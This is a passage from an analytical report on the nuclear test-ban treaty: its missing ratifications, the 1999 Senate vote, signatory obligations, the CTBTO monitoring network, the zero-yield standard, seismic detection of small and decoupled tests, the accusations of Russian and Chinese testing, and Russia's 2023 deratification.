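Six of the nine missing states have signed the treaty and three have not.

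| State | Signed | Reason it has given |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and the first Trump administration declined to ask for another vote |
| China | Yes | None for the delay; officials say they support the treaty and that the legislature is considering it |
| Russia | Yes | Withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position |
| Egypt | Yes | Israel remains outside the NPT |
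| Israel | Yes | Wants a finished inspection system that others cannot abuse, ratification by its neighbours, and equal standing in the treaty's regional group |
| Iran | Yes | Complained when it signed that the treaty did too little for disarmament and put Israel in the same regional group as Iran |
| India | No | No timetable for disarmament; the treaty favours states with advanced laboratories |
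| Pakistan | No | Will not sign unless India does |
| North Korea | No | None specific to the treaty; says it needs nuclear weapons because of American hostility |

The quarrel over regional groups affects who will sit on the treaty's 51-member council, which will decide, once the treaty is in force, whether to send inspectors to a suspicious site. Each region chooses its own members, and the Middle East and South Asia region has seven seats. Israel fears that Iran and the Arab states would keep it off the council.

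Several of these governments are waiting for one another. Pakistan is waiting for India, and Egypt and Israel each want the other to move first. Russia says it is waiting for the United States, and many analysts think China is too. American ratification might therefore bring in two more states, but that would still leave six. Describing the CTBT as one step short of entering into force understates the difficulty, since nine governments still have to ratify it and some have made their decisions depend on what their enemies do.

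### The Senate's vote in 1999

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Approval required a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes if every senator voted. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for it, 51 voted against and one voted "present". The Council on Foreign Relations counts the CTBT among only 22 treaties that have lost a vote on the Senate floor. According to the Council, Republicans objected that the treaty would make it harder to modernise American weapons and that other countries would cheat without being caught.

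The argument about modernisation was partly about whether existing warheads would keep working. The laboratory directors had just told the Senate that they could not guarantee it. Clinton responded by pointing to the treaty's withdrawal clause. He promised that if the government could no longer vouch for an important type of warhead without a test, he would be ready, in consultation with Congress, to leave the treaty. Opponents doubted that any president would do so once the world regarded the ban as permanent.

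The CIA had recently concluded that it could not monitor very small Russian tests well enough to be sure that Russia was complying. The international monitoring network could not resolve this doubt either, because the staff who were to build it had started work only in March 1997. Supporters replied that tests too small to detect would teach a violator little, and that the treaty would give the United States inspections it did not otherwise have. Even Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported most arms control treaties, was not persuaded.

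The politics made a serious debate unlikely. Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had refused for two years to hold hearings on the treaty because he wanted the Senate to deal first with missile defence and the Kyoto climate agreement. Democrats demanded a vote, and the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered them one within days in the autumn of 1999. They accepted, then discovered they were far short of the 67 votes they needed. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a delay, and Clinton asked for one too, but a small group of conservatives insisted on holding the vote. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty.

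Many senators who voted against the treaty would have preferred not to vote at all, so its defeat is poor evidence that the Senate had studied it and found it dangerous. A calmer debate might still not have produced 67 votes, because the senators who asked for a delay included both supporters and opponents.

Since 1999, the evidence that warheads can be kept reliable without testing has improved more than the evidence that cheating can be detected. The laboratories have finished the main tools that were incomplete then, and their directors have not asked for a test. The monitoring network, little more than a plan in 1999, detected all six North Korean explosions. A senator who voted no because the replacements for testing were unproven would have a weaker case today, but one who feared very small secret tests could still vote no and cite the present administration's accusations against Russia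 and China.

No president has brought the treaty back to a vote. Barack Obama promised in Prague in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but the Republicans gained six Senate seats the following year, and he concentrated on the New START treaty. Joe Biden supported the CTBT without pressing the Senate to reconsider it. The Senate can still approve the treaty, because the 1999 vote did not cancel the American signature.

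### What a signature requires

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, obliges a signatory not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose. In September 2016, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France stated jointly that a nuclear test would defeat the object and purpose of the CTBT. Koplow (2023), in *Russia, the CTBT, and International Law*, considers that statement authoritative and adds that the Security Council accepted the same interpretation in Resolution 2310.

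The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) claims that every signatory already has a legal duty not to test. If that is right, a test by the United States or China would break the law as well as a national policy.

But a government can end this duty much more easily than it could leave a treaty in force. Article 18 applies to a signatory only until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States has done this twice by sending a letter to the United Nations, once for the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court and once for the Arms Trade Treaty. Koplow notes that people often call this "unsigning", although the signature remains.

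It is debatable whether the United States has already made clear that it does not intend to become a party to the treaty. After the 1999 vote, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright assured other governments that the country would continue to respect its obligations as a signatory. Some Republican senators answered that the vote had ended those obligations. The first Trump administration raised the question again by refusing to seek ratification, but it sent no letter about the CTBT and continued to support the organisation in Vienna. A later administration that wanted to test could cite this history to claim that the duty had lapsed years ago. Most lawyers would probably disagree, but no court is likely to decide the matter.

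States that have ratified could escape the duty not to test in a different way. Their duty holds only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed", and thirty years is a long delay by any ordinary standard. Britain and France could therefore argue that the delay has freed them, but this argument is not open to the United States and China, which helped to cause the delay by not ratifying. Koplow thinks that a state could perhaps make the argument in principle. Russia did not use it when it withdrew its ratification, and he thinks Russia most likely still has a signatory's duty not to test.

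Governments that support the treaty do not treat this duty as a substitute for the ban. In their 2025 declaration, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, they asked all states to keep their moratoria but warned that these lack the "permanent and legally binding effect" of a treaty in force.

No signatory has declared a test since the CTBT opened for signature, and the three countries that have tested since then never signed it. Supporters of the treaty can reasonably find this encouraging, but Downs and colleagues would expect the same record even if signing had no effect, because a government that planned to test, such as India's, had good reason not to sign. The evidence that signing restrains governments would be stronger if a signatory had seriously wanted to test and decided against it because it had signed.

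### An organisation for a treaty that is not in force

The signatories began preparing to monitor the ban before all 44 required ratifications were in. In November 1996 they set up a temporary commission to make the preparations, and this is what people usually mean by the CTBTO. All signatories belong to it, including the six whose failure to ratify is holding up the treaty. At the end of 2025 it had 325 staff on fixed-term contracts, about two-thirds of them in work related to verification.

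The organisation's budget for 2026 is $80.6 million plus €58.7 million, which it adds up to $139.3 million by counting a euro as a dollar. Its members budgeted about $3.1 billion in all from 1997 to 2025, less than the United States requested for research and engineering on its warheads in 2026 alone.

Most of the money pays for the International Monitoring System, which will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete. By the end of 2025, the commission had certified that 293 of the stations met its technical standards. Of these, 155 record tremors in the ground, 11 detect sound in the oceans and 54 detect very low-frequency sound in the air. The remaining 73 collect radioactive particles, and some also measure the radioactive gases that can leak from an underground explosion. Work had not begun on 13 other stations.

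The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, where analysts process them and pass the results to every signatory. Governments then draw their own conclusions. The CTBTO can report where and when an event took place and how large it was, but it has no power to declare a state guilty.

Governments have continued to cooperate even when they have turned against the treaty or each other. Russia completed the last of its 32 facilities in December 2023, a month after it withdrew its ratification. Robert Floyd told Kommersant in November 2026 that Russia still sends its data to Vienna. The United States has given software to the data centre, and China had another station certified in 2025. Each of these modest contributions makes it a little easier for other countries to see whether the contributor is testing.

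The network also helps scientists warn of tsunamis, monitor earthquakes and track whales, which may help to explain why governments keep paying for it. A coastal state with no interest in nuclear weapons can benefit from its membership every year, even if nobody tests.

The commission's finances have weakened, however. By the end of 2025 it had collected about 84 per cent of that year's dues, compared with about 95 per cent of the dollar portion and 93 per cent of the euro portion a year earlier. Only 104 states had paid in full. The members froze the 2026 budget in cash terms, although many stations need new equipment and the commission warns that it cannot keep running worn-out machinery. Because it depends on annual contributions, the commission could decline slowly without any government formally leaving.

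### The inspections nobody can request

The most important thing missing is the right to inspect a suspicious site. Stations can show that an explosion probably took place, but proving that it was nuclear may take a visit. Under the treaty, any party could ask for an inspection, using data from the network or from its own satellites and sensors. The council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members would have to agree. Inspectors could then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive traces, aftershocks and signs of digging.

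The CTBT's inspection rules settle much of the argument that the negotiators of 1958 to 1963 could not resolve. They set no yearly quota on inspections and give the suspected state no veto. A request needs majority approval, which protects governments against harassment but could also protect a violator with many supporters.

The CTBTO cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force, so it can only practise them. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, gathered in the Namibian desert for an exercise in finding evidence of an imaginary nuclear test. Some played the inspectors, and others played the inspected country or the governments that had demanded the inspection. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes it as only the third full exercise in the organisation's history,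 after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

Inspections might help to settle the dispute over the American accusations against Russia and China. The CTBTO has people trained to investigate such claims but no authority to send them. Governments could arrange more limited checks among themselves without ratifying the treaty. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons complex, proposed that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments, according to the Arms Control Association. That would reveal less than an inspection of a whole test site.

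The treaty would also add modest penalties. Parties could suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures against it or refer the case to the United Nations. Russia, China and the United States could each veto any Security Council action, so inspections would probably strengthen the ban more than these penalties would.

### Informal restraint or an unfinished treaty?

Today's restraint is legally informal, since the treaty's ban does not yet bind any state. In other respects, it seems very different from the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, which rested on three governments' public statements.

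| | 1958–61 moratorium | Today | With the CTBT in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common text | None | A treaty with 188 signatures | The same treaty, as binding law |
| Legal duty | None | Signatories must not defeat the treaty's purpose | Parties must not carry out any nuclear explosion |
| Monitoring | National sensors; a plan for 170 posts | National sensors and 293 certified international stations | The complete international network as well as national sensors |
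| Inspection | Governments disagreed on the number and the rules | Governments have agreed the rules but cannot use them | On request, if 30 council members agree |
| Organisation | None | A preparatory commission | A permanent organisation with a council |
| Leaving | A public announcement | A public announcement; signatories can end their legal duty by letter | Six months' notice, with reasons |

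The treaty's common text has removed some of the confusion of the first moratorium, such as doubts about when testing should stop and whose tests counted. A signatory that set off an ordinary nuclear explosion today could not claim to have misunderstood the treaty. It could plausibly make that claim only about very small experiments.

The network also lets governments check one another's claims about nuclear tests. Soviet scientists could not check the secret American earthquake estimates of 1959, but every signatory now receives the same data from Vienna. A government that reports a large explosion therefore needs evidence to be believed, and smaller countries can examine that evidence without relying on Washington or Moscow. This probably makes false alarms less likely to end restraint on testing, at least for explosions large enough for the network to detect.

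But better monitoring would not have prevented the Soviet breach of the moratorium in 1961, because Khrushchev tested openly and for reasons other than fear of American cheating. The treaty, even though it is not in force, gives other countries firmer legal grounds to condemn such a test, which might have made Khrushchev hesitate longer. It does not give them more time to respond, because the six months' notice of withdrawal in Article IX applies only once the treaty is in force. Until then, a signatory could tell the United Nations that it no longer intends to become a party and test as soon as its engineers are ready.

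## What counts as a test, and whether a small one can be detected

The monitoring network would almost certainly detect an ordinary nuclear test, so governments that accuse one another of cheating now argue about very small ones. They do not fully trust each other to draw the same line between permitted and forbidden experiments, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a forbidden one has taken place.

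### Where an explosion begins

Physicists describe a chain reaction by *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Suppose a reaction starts with 100 neutrons. If *k* is 0.9, about 35 are left after ten generations and the reaction is dying out. If *k* is 1.1, there are about 260 and the number keeps rising. If *k* is 2, there are more than 100,000. In a bomb, ten generations take roughly a ten-millionth of a second.

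The zero-yield standard forbids any test with a self-sustaining fission chain reaction (*k* ≥ 1), however small. The name is slightly misleading, because some atoms split and release energy even in a reaction that is dying out. According to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the Berlin research institute SWP, an American subcritical experiment releases nuclear energy equal to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT.

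In a hydronuclear experiment, scientists set off a weapon's chemical explosive around a much reduced amount of uranium or plutonium. The experiment can be designed to stay just below criticality, with *k* slightly under 1, or to go just above it.

| Experiment | Chain reaction | Nuclear energy released | Zero-yield standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcritical | Dies out | Far less than a gram of TNT | Allowed |
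| Hydronuclear | Dies out or barely sustains itself | Usually pounds of TNT or less | Allowed only if the reaction dies out |
| Full explosive test | Grows rapidly | Tons to megatons of TNT | Forbidden |

### The experiments at Los Alamos, 1960–61

The United States carried out hydronuclear experiments during the first moratorium because of a safety problem, according to *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a report for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In older bombs, crews could keep the nuclear core apart from the chemical explosive. Newer, more compact designs often left no room for that, so a crash or fire that set off the explosive at a single point might cause a nuclear explosion. In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers reported that the danger seemed to depend on exactly where the detonation started. Earlier safety tests might therefore have missed the dangerous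 points, which put the safety of four weapon systems already in service in doubt.

The computers of the time could not settle the question, and the moratorium ruled out a normal test. The laboratory proposed starting with so little nuclear material that no chain reaction could occur, then adding a little more each time and stopping at an agreed limit. Eisenhower approved the plan on the understanding that no experiment would yield more than a pound of TNT. On 31 December 1959 Washington told the laboratory that this kind of experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium.

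The first experiment took place on 12 January 1960. Los Alamos carried out 35, and the Livermore laboratory a smaller number in Nevada. The largest energy release in the first few months was equivalent to about a thousandth of a pound of explosive. The largest at Los Alamos, in June 1961, was equivalent to four-tenths of a pound, roughly the amount in a hand grenade.

The work probably prevented accidents. In 1966 an American bomber crashed near Palomares in Spain, and the explosive in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off without any nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt say a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times as likely if the laboratory had not modified the weapon after the experiments, but they do not say how likely it was to begin with.

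They argue that these were not nuclear explosions, which they define as releasing at least about as much energy per gram as chemical explosive does. The zero-yield standard is stricter. A few of the experiments reached the point where a reaction sustains itself, so at least some would probably break the ban as the United States reads it today. In 1960 the two sides had never discussed such experiments, and Eisenhower's government decided the matter alone and in secret, with a public announcement ready in case it needed one. Moscow could reasonably have complained if it had found out.

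The question came up again in the late 1970s, when the Carter administration was negotiating a test ban with Britain and the Soviet Union. After a long internal argument, American officials decided that a ban should allow experiments with yields of up to 100 pounds, 250 times the largest release at Los Alamos. Most of those involved did not know that the laboratory had already run such experiments.

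### Why the treaty gives no number

The CTBT's negotiators also had to decide in 1994 whether to allow explosions below a set yield. The United States at first wanted to permit yields of up to four pounds of TNT. Other nuclear powers wanted higher limits, with Russia reportedly favoring tons and France hundreds of tons. Any limit would have made explosions below it legal, and countries without nuclear weapons objected that this would not be a comprehensive ban.

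In August 1995 France, under heavy criticism for its planned tests in the Pacific, declared that it would support a ban without exceptions. President Clinton took the same position the next day. Britain followed in September and Russia in April 1996. China held out longest because it also wanted an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions; it dropped that demand in June 1996.

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. American officials thought a technical definition was unnecessary and likely to cause trouble, because governments would have had to discuss physics close to their weapons secrets. The zero-yield standard therefore rests on what the five powers said during and after the negotiations. The Arms Control Association says all five understand the ban this way. American opponents of the treaty have long doubted that Russia and China do, and there is no agreed wording to cite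 in reply.

A limit of one kiloton would have been much easier to monitor, but it would have allowed a good deal of weapons development. A limit of zero is simple to state and closes that loophole, but it also forbids experiments that no instrument outside the test site could detect. An explosion the size of a hand grenade's, 100 feet underground, is too weak for a distant seismometer to record.

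### How large a small test looks

For explosions in hard rock in geologically quiet regions, seismologists often use the relation *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. This gives a magnitude of 4.45 for a one-kiloton test and 3.7 for a test of 100 tons (0.1 kilotons).

A government can weaken the tremor by decoupling, which means exploding the device in a large underground cavity. Rock packed tightly around a bomb shatters and sends out strong waves. In a big enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls, so they flex instead of breaking. The best result on record reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70, according to a 2012 report by the American National Academies of Sciences cited in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). For a one-kiloton explosion, that factor lowers the magnitude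 by 0.75 × log₁₀ 70, or about 1.4, to about 3.1.

| Actual yield | Magnitude in solid rock | Decoupled by a factor of 20 | Decoupled by a factor of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 500 tons | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 100 tons | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The last column is close to the best case for a country hiding a test. The factor of 70 comes from a 1966 American experiment in a Mississippi salt dome, in a cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion. The National Academies expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock, and China's declared underground tests took place in granite and similar rock. A tester also can't know the factor beforehand. One who expects 70 and gets 20 produces a tremor about 0.4 magnitude units larger than planned. The tester must also dispose of the excavated rock and keep in the radioactive gas.

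Seismologists derived the relation between magnitude and yield mainly from much larger tests, so its estimates for explosions of a few tons are rough guesses. Even if the relation is right, an error of 0.2 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of nearly two.

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, overstated what its network can do when he said in October 2025 that it "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO (2025)). A few months later he gave a worldwide detection threshold of about 500 tonnes. Stations can detect smaller explosions at places where they have recorded earlier tests, because analysts can compare a new tremor with the old recordings. Two experts at Livermore, whom Liang cites, wrote in 2020 that this could reveal an underground explosion of a few tons or less.

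Analysts must also work out what caused the tremor. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces mainly compressional waves. An earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault, produces stronger shear waves and stronger surface waves. Fyen and Ringdal (1993), using recordings made in Norway, could easily tell two large Chinese tests from an earthquake by their surface waves. They could not use this method on a smaller aftershock because the ground was still vibrating from the main earthquake an hour later. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, found that a magnitude 4.8 event near the Chinese test site looked more like the region's earlier earthquakes than its earlier tests. That event moved the ground about a hundred times as much as a magnitude 2.75 event would. Fewer stations record weaker tremors, and background noise hides the smaller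 details that analysts need.

### How Washington overestimated Soviet yields

Geology can also make a test look larger than it was. In the 1970s and 1980s, American analysts had most of their experience with explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs part of the seismic energy. The main Soviet site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that carries seismic waves much better, so an explosion of the same size produced a larger signal there than in Nevada.

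The effect was large enough to make a legal test look like a violation. In the hard-rock relation above, which fits Semipalatinsk well, a test at the 150-kiloton limit of the 1974 treaty has a magnitude of about 6.1. A common relation for Nevada is *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*. An analyst who applied it to that magnitude would conclude that the Soviets had exploded more than 450 kilotons, three times the limit.

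American analysts corrected for the difference, but for years many corrected too little. The CIA lowered its estimates in 1986. Two years later each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The visitors ran a cable down a hole near the device and timed how fast the shock wave crushed the cable, which gave them the yield without relying on distant seismometers. In 1990 the two governments added such measurements to the treaty, and it finally entered into force.

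This history is encouraging in that the dispute was technical and measurement largely ended it. But that took more than a decade, and it was possible because each side was openly exploding large devices at known places. Measuring a test with a cable placed beside it requires the host's cooperation, so the method cannot be used on a test the host denies.

### The accusations against Russia

In May 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, said that Russia was probably not keeping its moratorium in line with the zero-yield standard. When pressed, he made the weaker claim that Russia had the capability to carry out tests that would break that standard. The State Department's 2020 report on arms control compliance went further, saying that Russia had conducted experiments with some nuclear yield since declaring its moratorium, but that the United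 States did not know how many experiments with a self-sustaining reaction, if any, Russia had conducted in 2019. Russia denies any violation.

Those public statements included no date, yield or seismic recording that outsiders could check. Experiments with yields equivalent to a few pounds of TNT would not register on seismometers abroad, so the lack of a recording doesn't clear Russia. American agencies may have intercepted communications or have sources at the test site. Other governments have to decide how far to trust Washington's interpretation of evidence they cannot see.

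### The tremor of 22 June 2020

The accusation against China is more specific. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear test with some yield on 22 June 2020, according to Michigan Public (2026). He also said China was preparing tests of hundreds of tons and was using decoupling to hide its work. Earlier American reports were vaguer. In 2019 the State Department said China had probably carried out "tests or experiments" related to nuclear weapons the year before, but did not conclude that they broke the CTBT.

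On 17 February another official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away, at the Lop Nur test site in western China. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but "a singular explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that the United States was inventing a pretext for its own tests.

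The CTBTO's response changed over those eleven days. On 6 February Floyd said that the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at the time, and that closer analysis had not changed that finding (CTBTO (2026)). On 17 February he said that it had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", far below the 500-tonne level, and that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from the network's data alone (CTBTO (2026)). Both statements can be true, because an ordinary test of several hundred tons would have had a magnitude of about 4, and the network detected nothing close to that. But many people took the first statement to mean that there had been no test, which the data could not show.

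NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, found one small signal from the region at the time of the alleged test. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it, so NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no significant change between images of the northern tunnel area from March and June 2020, although China could have tested elsewhere on the site or left nothing visible from above.

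SWP makes the strongest public case that the event was a nuclear test. It treats the two signals as an explosion and the collapse of the cavity 12 seconds later. It also cites an American estimate that the explosion appeared equivalent to 10 tons of TNT. If China had decoupled it by a factor of 20 to 40, the actual yield would have been at least 200 to 400 tons, far more than that of the chemical explosives in a permitted weapons experiment.

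This case has two weaknesses. First, the CTBTO's estimated positions for the two events are almost 60 kilometres apart, but a cavity collapses where the explosion was. Positions estimated from such weak signals can easily be wrong by tens of kilometres, so a collapse remains possible, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to be sure either event was at the test site. Second, the figure of 200 to 400 tons assumes decoupling, which is part of what has to be proved. Without a cavity, the figure is 10 tons, an unremarkable amount of chemical explosive. In 1993 the United States set off about a kiloton of chemical explosive underground in Nevada for research on detection.

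The published evidence therefore fits a muffled nuclear test, but also a chemical explosion or a small earthquake. American intelligence agencies believe that China has conducted a series of very small tests, according to a Washington Post report that UNITED24 Media summarised in March 2026. If the United States could show evidence of a series, that would be harder to dismiss than a single tremor.

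### What a cheat would gain

How much the accusations matter depends heavily on yield. Thorn and Westervelt thought hydronuclear experiments were valuable, but concluded that they contribute "essentially nothing" to new boosted weapons, in which hydrogen gas begins to fuse only after a considerable nuclear explosion is under way. The experiments also could not show whether an existing boosted warhead would work properly.

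A country would learn more from larger secret tests. The National Academies judged that explosions below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons. Between 100 tons and a kiloton, a country could improve its implosion designs and confirm that compact warheads work. If China did test at 200 to 400 tons, it could have learned things that American designers now have to calculate.

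SWP considers a weapons-design test more plausible than a safety test, partly because that yield would be unusually high for a safety test. The American record makes a failed safety test a little easier to imagine. Thorn and Westervelt note that when a design proved unsafe, such a test could release energy equivalent to tons of TNT instead of almost none. A yield of that size would fit the unadjusted estimate of 10 tons much better than the adjusted one, but it would still violate the zero-yield standard.

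China has a stronger motive than the United States to run such risks, because it has declared only 45 tests and had poorer instruments when it carried them out. That motive is some reason to take the accusation seriously, but also to treat it carefully, because analysts who expect a country to cheat are more likely to see cheating in an ambiguous tremor, as the American earthquake estimates of 1959 showed.

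### An American experiment with chemical explosives

On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons complex, set off chemical explosives underground at its Nevada site to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The experiment, held in P Tunnel, concerned the kind of decoupled explosion that Washington accuses China of conducting, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Scientists also released radiotracers, substances they can follow in tiny amounts, presumably to learn how gas from a hidden test might seep through the rock. They plan to use the measurements to check their models and improve the software that searches for explosions.

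The work could make a future test harder to hide, but rock in Nevada differs from rock at Lop Nur, and such differences mattered in the Soviet dispute. It cannot supply the recordings that stations failed to make in 2020. The agency's head, Brandon Williams, also wanted to discourage cheating. "You cannot evade American innovation," he said in a statement quoted in KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts*.

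A sceptical Chinese official could point out that the American experiment was also an underground explosion at an old nuclear test site, and that seismometers alone cannot readily tell a chemical explosion from a nuclear one of the same size. Washington announced the experiment the same day, which makes its account more credible. But other countries still have only the US government's word for what happened in the tunnel, and the United States does not accept China's word about Lop Nur.

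### Can restraint survive suspicion?

Testing restraint has lasted for years at a time despite suspicions of cheating. The United States kept to the 150-kiloton limit while suspecting the Soviet Union of exceeding it. Since 2019, American officials have accused Russia and China of secret tests, but the United States has not tested in response.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is only a partial comparison, however. American laboratories could keep testing under its limit, so a few oversized Soviet explosions would not have put them at much of a disadvantage. Under the present moratorium, a government that suspects cheating has itself given up all nuclear tests, so it has much more reason to feel cheated if it believes its rivals are learning from tests of several hundred tons.

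Unproven accusations can weaken restraint even if they are false. They give people who already want to test a reason that sounds defensive, and President Trump has cited testing by other countries to justify a return to American tests. An innocent government would also struggle to clear itself, because it cannot prove that a tremor six years ago was natural. The monitoring network can help disprove some false accusations. When people on social media claimed that two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests, Floyd cited his organisation's analysis to reject the claim, according to Rudaw. The network could not clear China in the same way, because the signals of June 2020 were too weak.

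Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the international network has had no known major failures. That record is good for larger explosions but means less for very small ones, because a test that the network missed and nobody else discovered would not count as a known failure.

Suspicion of secret tests has so far not been enough to make a country test. The American government tolerated such suspicion when its laboratories said they did not need to test and its leaders saw more to lose than to gain. Suspicion would be more dangerous in a government that wanted to test for other reasons, because officials who argued for patience could not show it was wrong.

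### Opening the test sites

Inspections under the CTBT cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, so several proposals would have governments invite one another voluntarily. The most limited, made by the United States in 2023, would place radiation detectors at subcritical experiments. A burst of neutrons and gamma rays well above the expected level would suggest that the chain reaction had sustained itself. The measurements could therefore show that a particular experiment respected the zero-yield standard, which no distant sensor can do. They would not cover experiments in the next tunnel, or in the same one a month earlier. The hosts would also worry that detailed readings might reveal how much plutonium they had used and how the device behaved, so both sides would have to agree on instruments that revealed less detail than physicists would like.

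Visitors without instruments would learn less. All three countries have been building at their old test sites, and a visitor could see whether a new tunnel held equipment for a subcritical experiment or a shaft deep enough for something larger. But many of the cables, cranes and drilling rigs are used for both.

A visit to Lop Nur now would probably not settle what happened in June 2020. After a suspected test, inspectors look for radioactive gases that decay within weeks or months. Longer-lived traces might remain deep underground, but inspectors would have to know where to drill, and China would have to let them drill in ground that its declared tests have already contaminated.

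Extra seismometers close to the test sites would do more to resolve future accusations. A station 20 kilometres from a small explosion records far more detail than one 700 kilometres away, and several could locate the source precisely enough to show whether it was under a tunnel or on a natural fault. Even these stations would miss experiments of a few pounds unless they were very close. SWP also recommends that governments share more data from their own stations and give notice of civilian underground explosions. Notice would let other countries discount a mining blast before anyone called it a nuclear test, and a blast of known size and location would help them interpret later tremors from the same area.

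These measures depend on governments that have so far shown little interest. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to the Nevada site, and according to SWP, China and Russia both declined. Refusing does not prove guilt, since Khrushchev kept inspectors out partly to hide how weak his forces were. China, with far fewer tests and warheads than the United States, may have a similar reason. But Beijing would be better able to rebut the accusation about June 2020 if it had allowed foreign seismologists to install instruments near Lop Nur before then.

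## Russia's withdrawal of ratification and the American threat to test

Since 2023 the two countries with the most nuclear weapons have each weakened their commitment not to test. Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT in November 2023 but said it would continue to refrain from testing. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered American tests, although the legal position of the United States had not changed. Neither country has declared a test since.

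### Four weeks in Moscow

In February 2023 Vladimir Putin said that Russia would test only if the United States did so first. He was less definite on 5 October, when he told the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual conference in Sochi, that he was "not ready to say now" whether Russia needed tests, as Kuramitsu (2023) reports in *Russia 'Deratifies' Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. He also complained that the United States had signed the CTBT in 1996 but never ratified it, while Russia had ratified it in 2000, and suggested a "tit-for-tat response".

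Parliament acted on the hint the next day, when Vyacheslav Volodin, speaker of the Duma, the lower house, announced that its leaders would discuss revoking the ratification. "Washington and Brussels have launched a war against our country," he wrote, according to The Daily Beast's *Russia to Mull Revoking Ratification of Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Duma took up the bill on 17 October and gave it final approval on 18 October, by 415 votes to none, though some accounts, including Kuramitsu's, date the vote to 17 October. The upper house, the Federation Council, approved it on 25 October by 156 votes to none.

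Putin signed the law on 2 November, and it took effect that day. On 3 November the Foreign Ministry said that its minister, Sergei Lavrov, had notified the United Nations, according to Interfax's *Russia notifies UN of CTBT ratification withdrawal*. The withdrawal took four weeks, compared with the more than three and a half years between Russia's signature and ratification.

On 10 October Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, accused the United States of preparing its Nevada test site, and the State Department denied any plan to test. Hours after the Duma voted, American scientists set off chemical explosives underground at the site, according to the Lieber Institute's *An Assessment of Russia's Withdrawal from the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2024). They wanted to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, which the treaty allows, but the timing was unlikely to reassure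 Russian officials.

### What Russia gave up and what it kept

Russia revoked its ratification but is still a signatory of the treaty, though headlines often describe it as leaving and the Lieber Institute's title uses "withdrawal". The Foreign Ministry said in November 2023 that Russia kept "all rights and obligations" as a signatory, would go on working in the preparatory commission in Vienna and would maintain its moratorium. According to TASS's *CTBT deratification puts Russia on par with US* (2023), a memorandum attached to the law also distinguished between revoking ratification and quitting the treaty.

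Floyd called the Duma's decision "very disappointing and deeply regrettable", but he also passed on Russia's assurance that it would keep running its monitoring stations and share their data with everyone. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Moves to Cancel Ratification of Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* suggests that the monitoring network gives Moscow a reason not to go further. If Russia left altogether, it would presumably lose access to data from other countries' stations, including stations that monitor for American and Chinese tests.

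The law's clearest effect was to raise the number of ratifications the treaty still needs to enter into force from eight to nine. It also gave Russia back a veto over entry into force. Before November 2023, ratification by the other eight governments would have made the ban binding on Russia even if its leaders had come to oppose it. The gain for Russia is small, because the other eight are not expected to ratify soon.

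### Parity, Ukraine or preparation for a test

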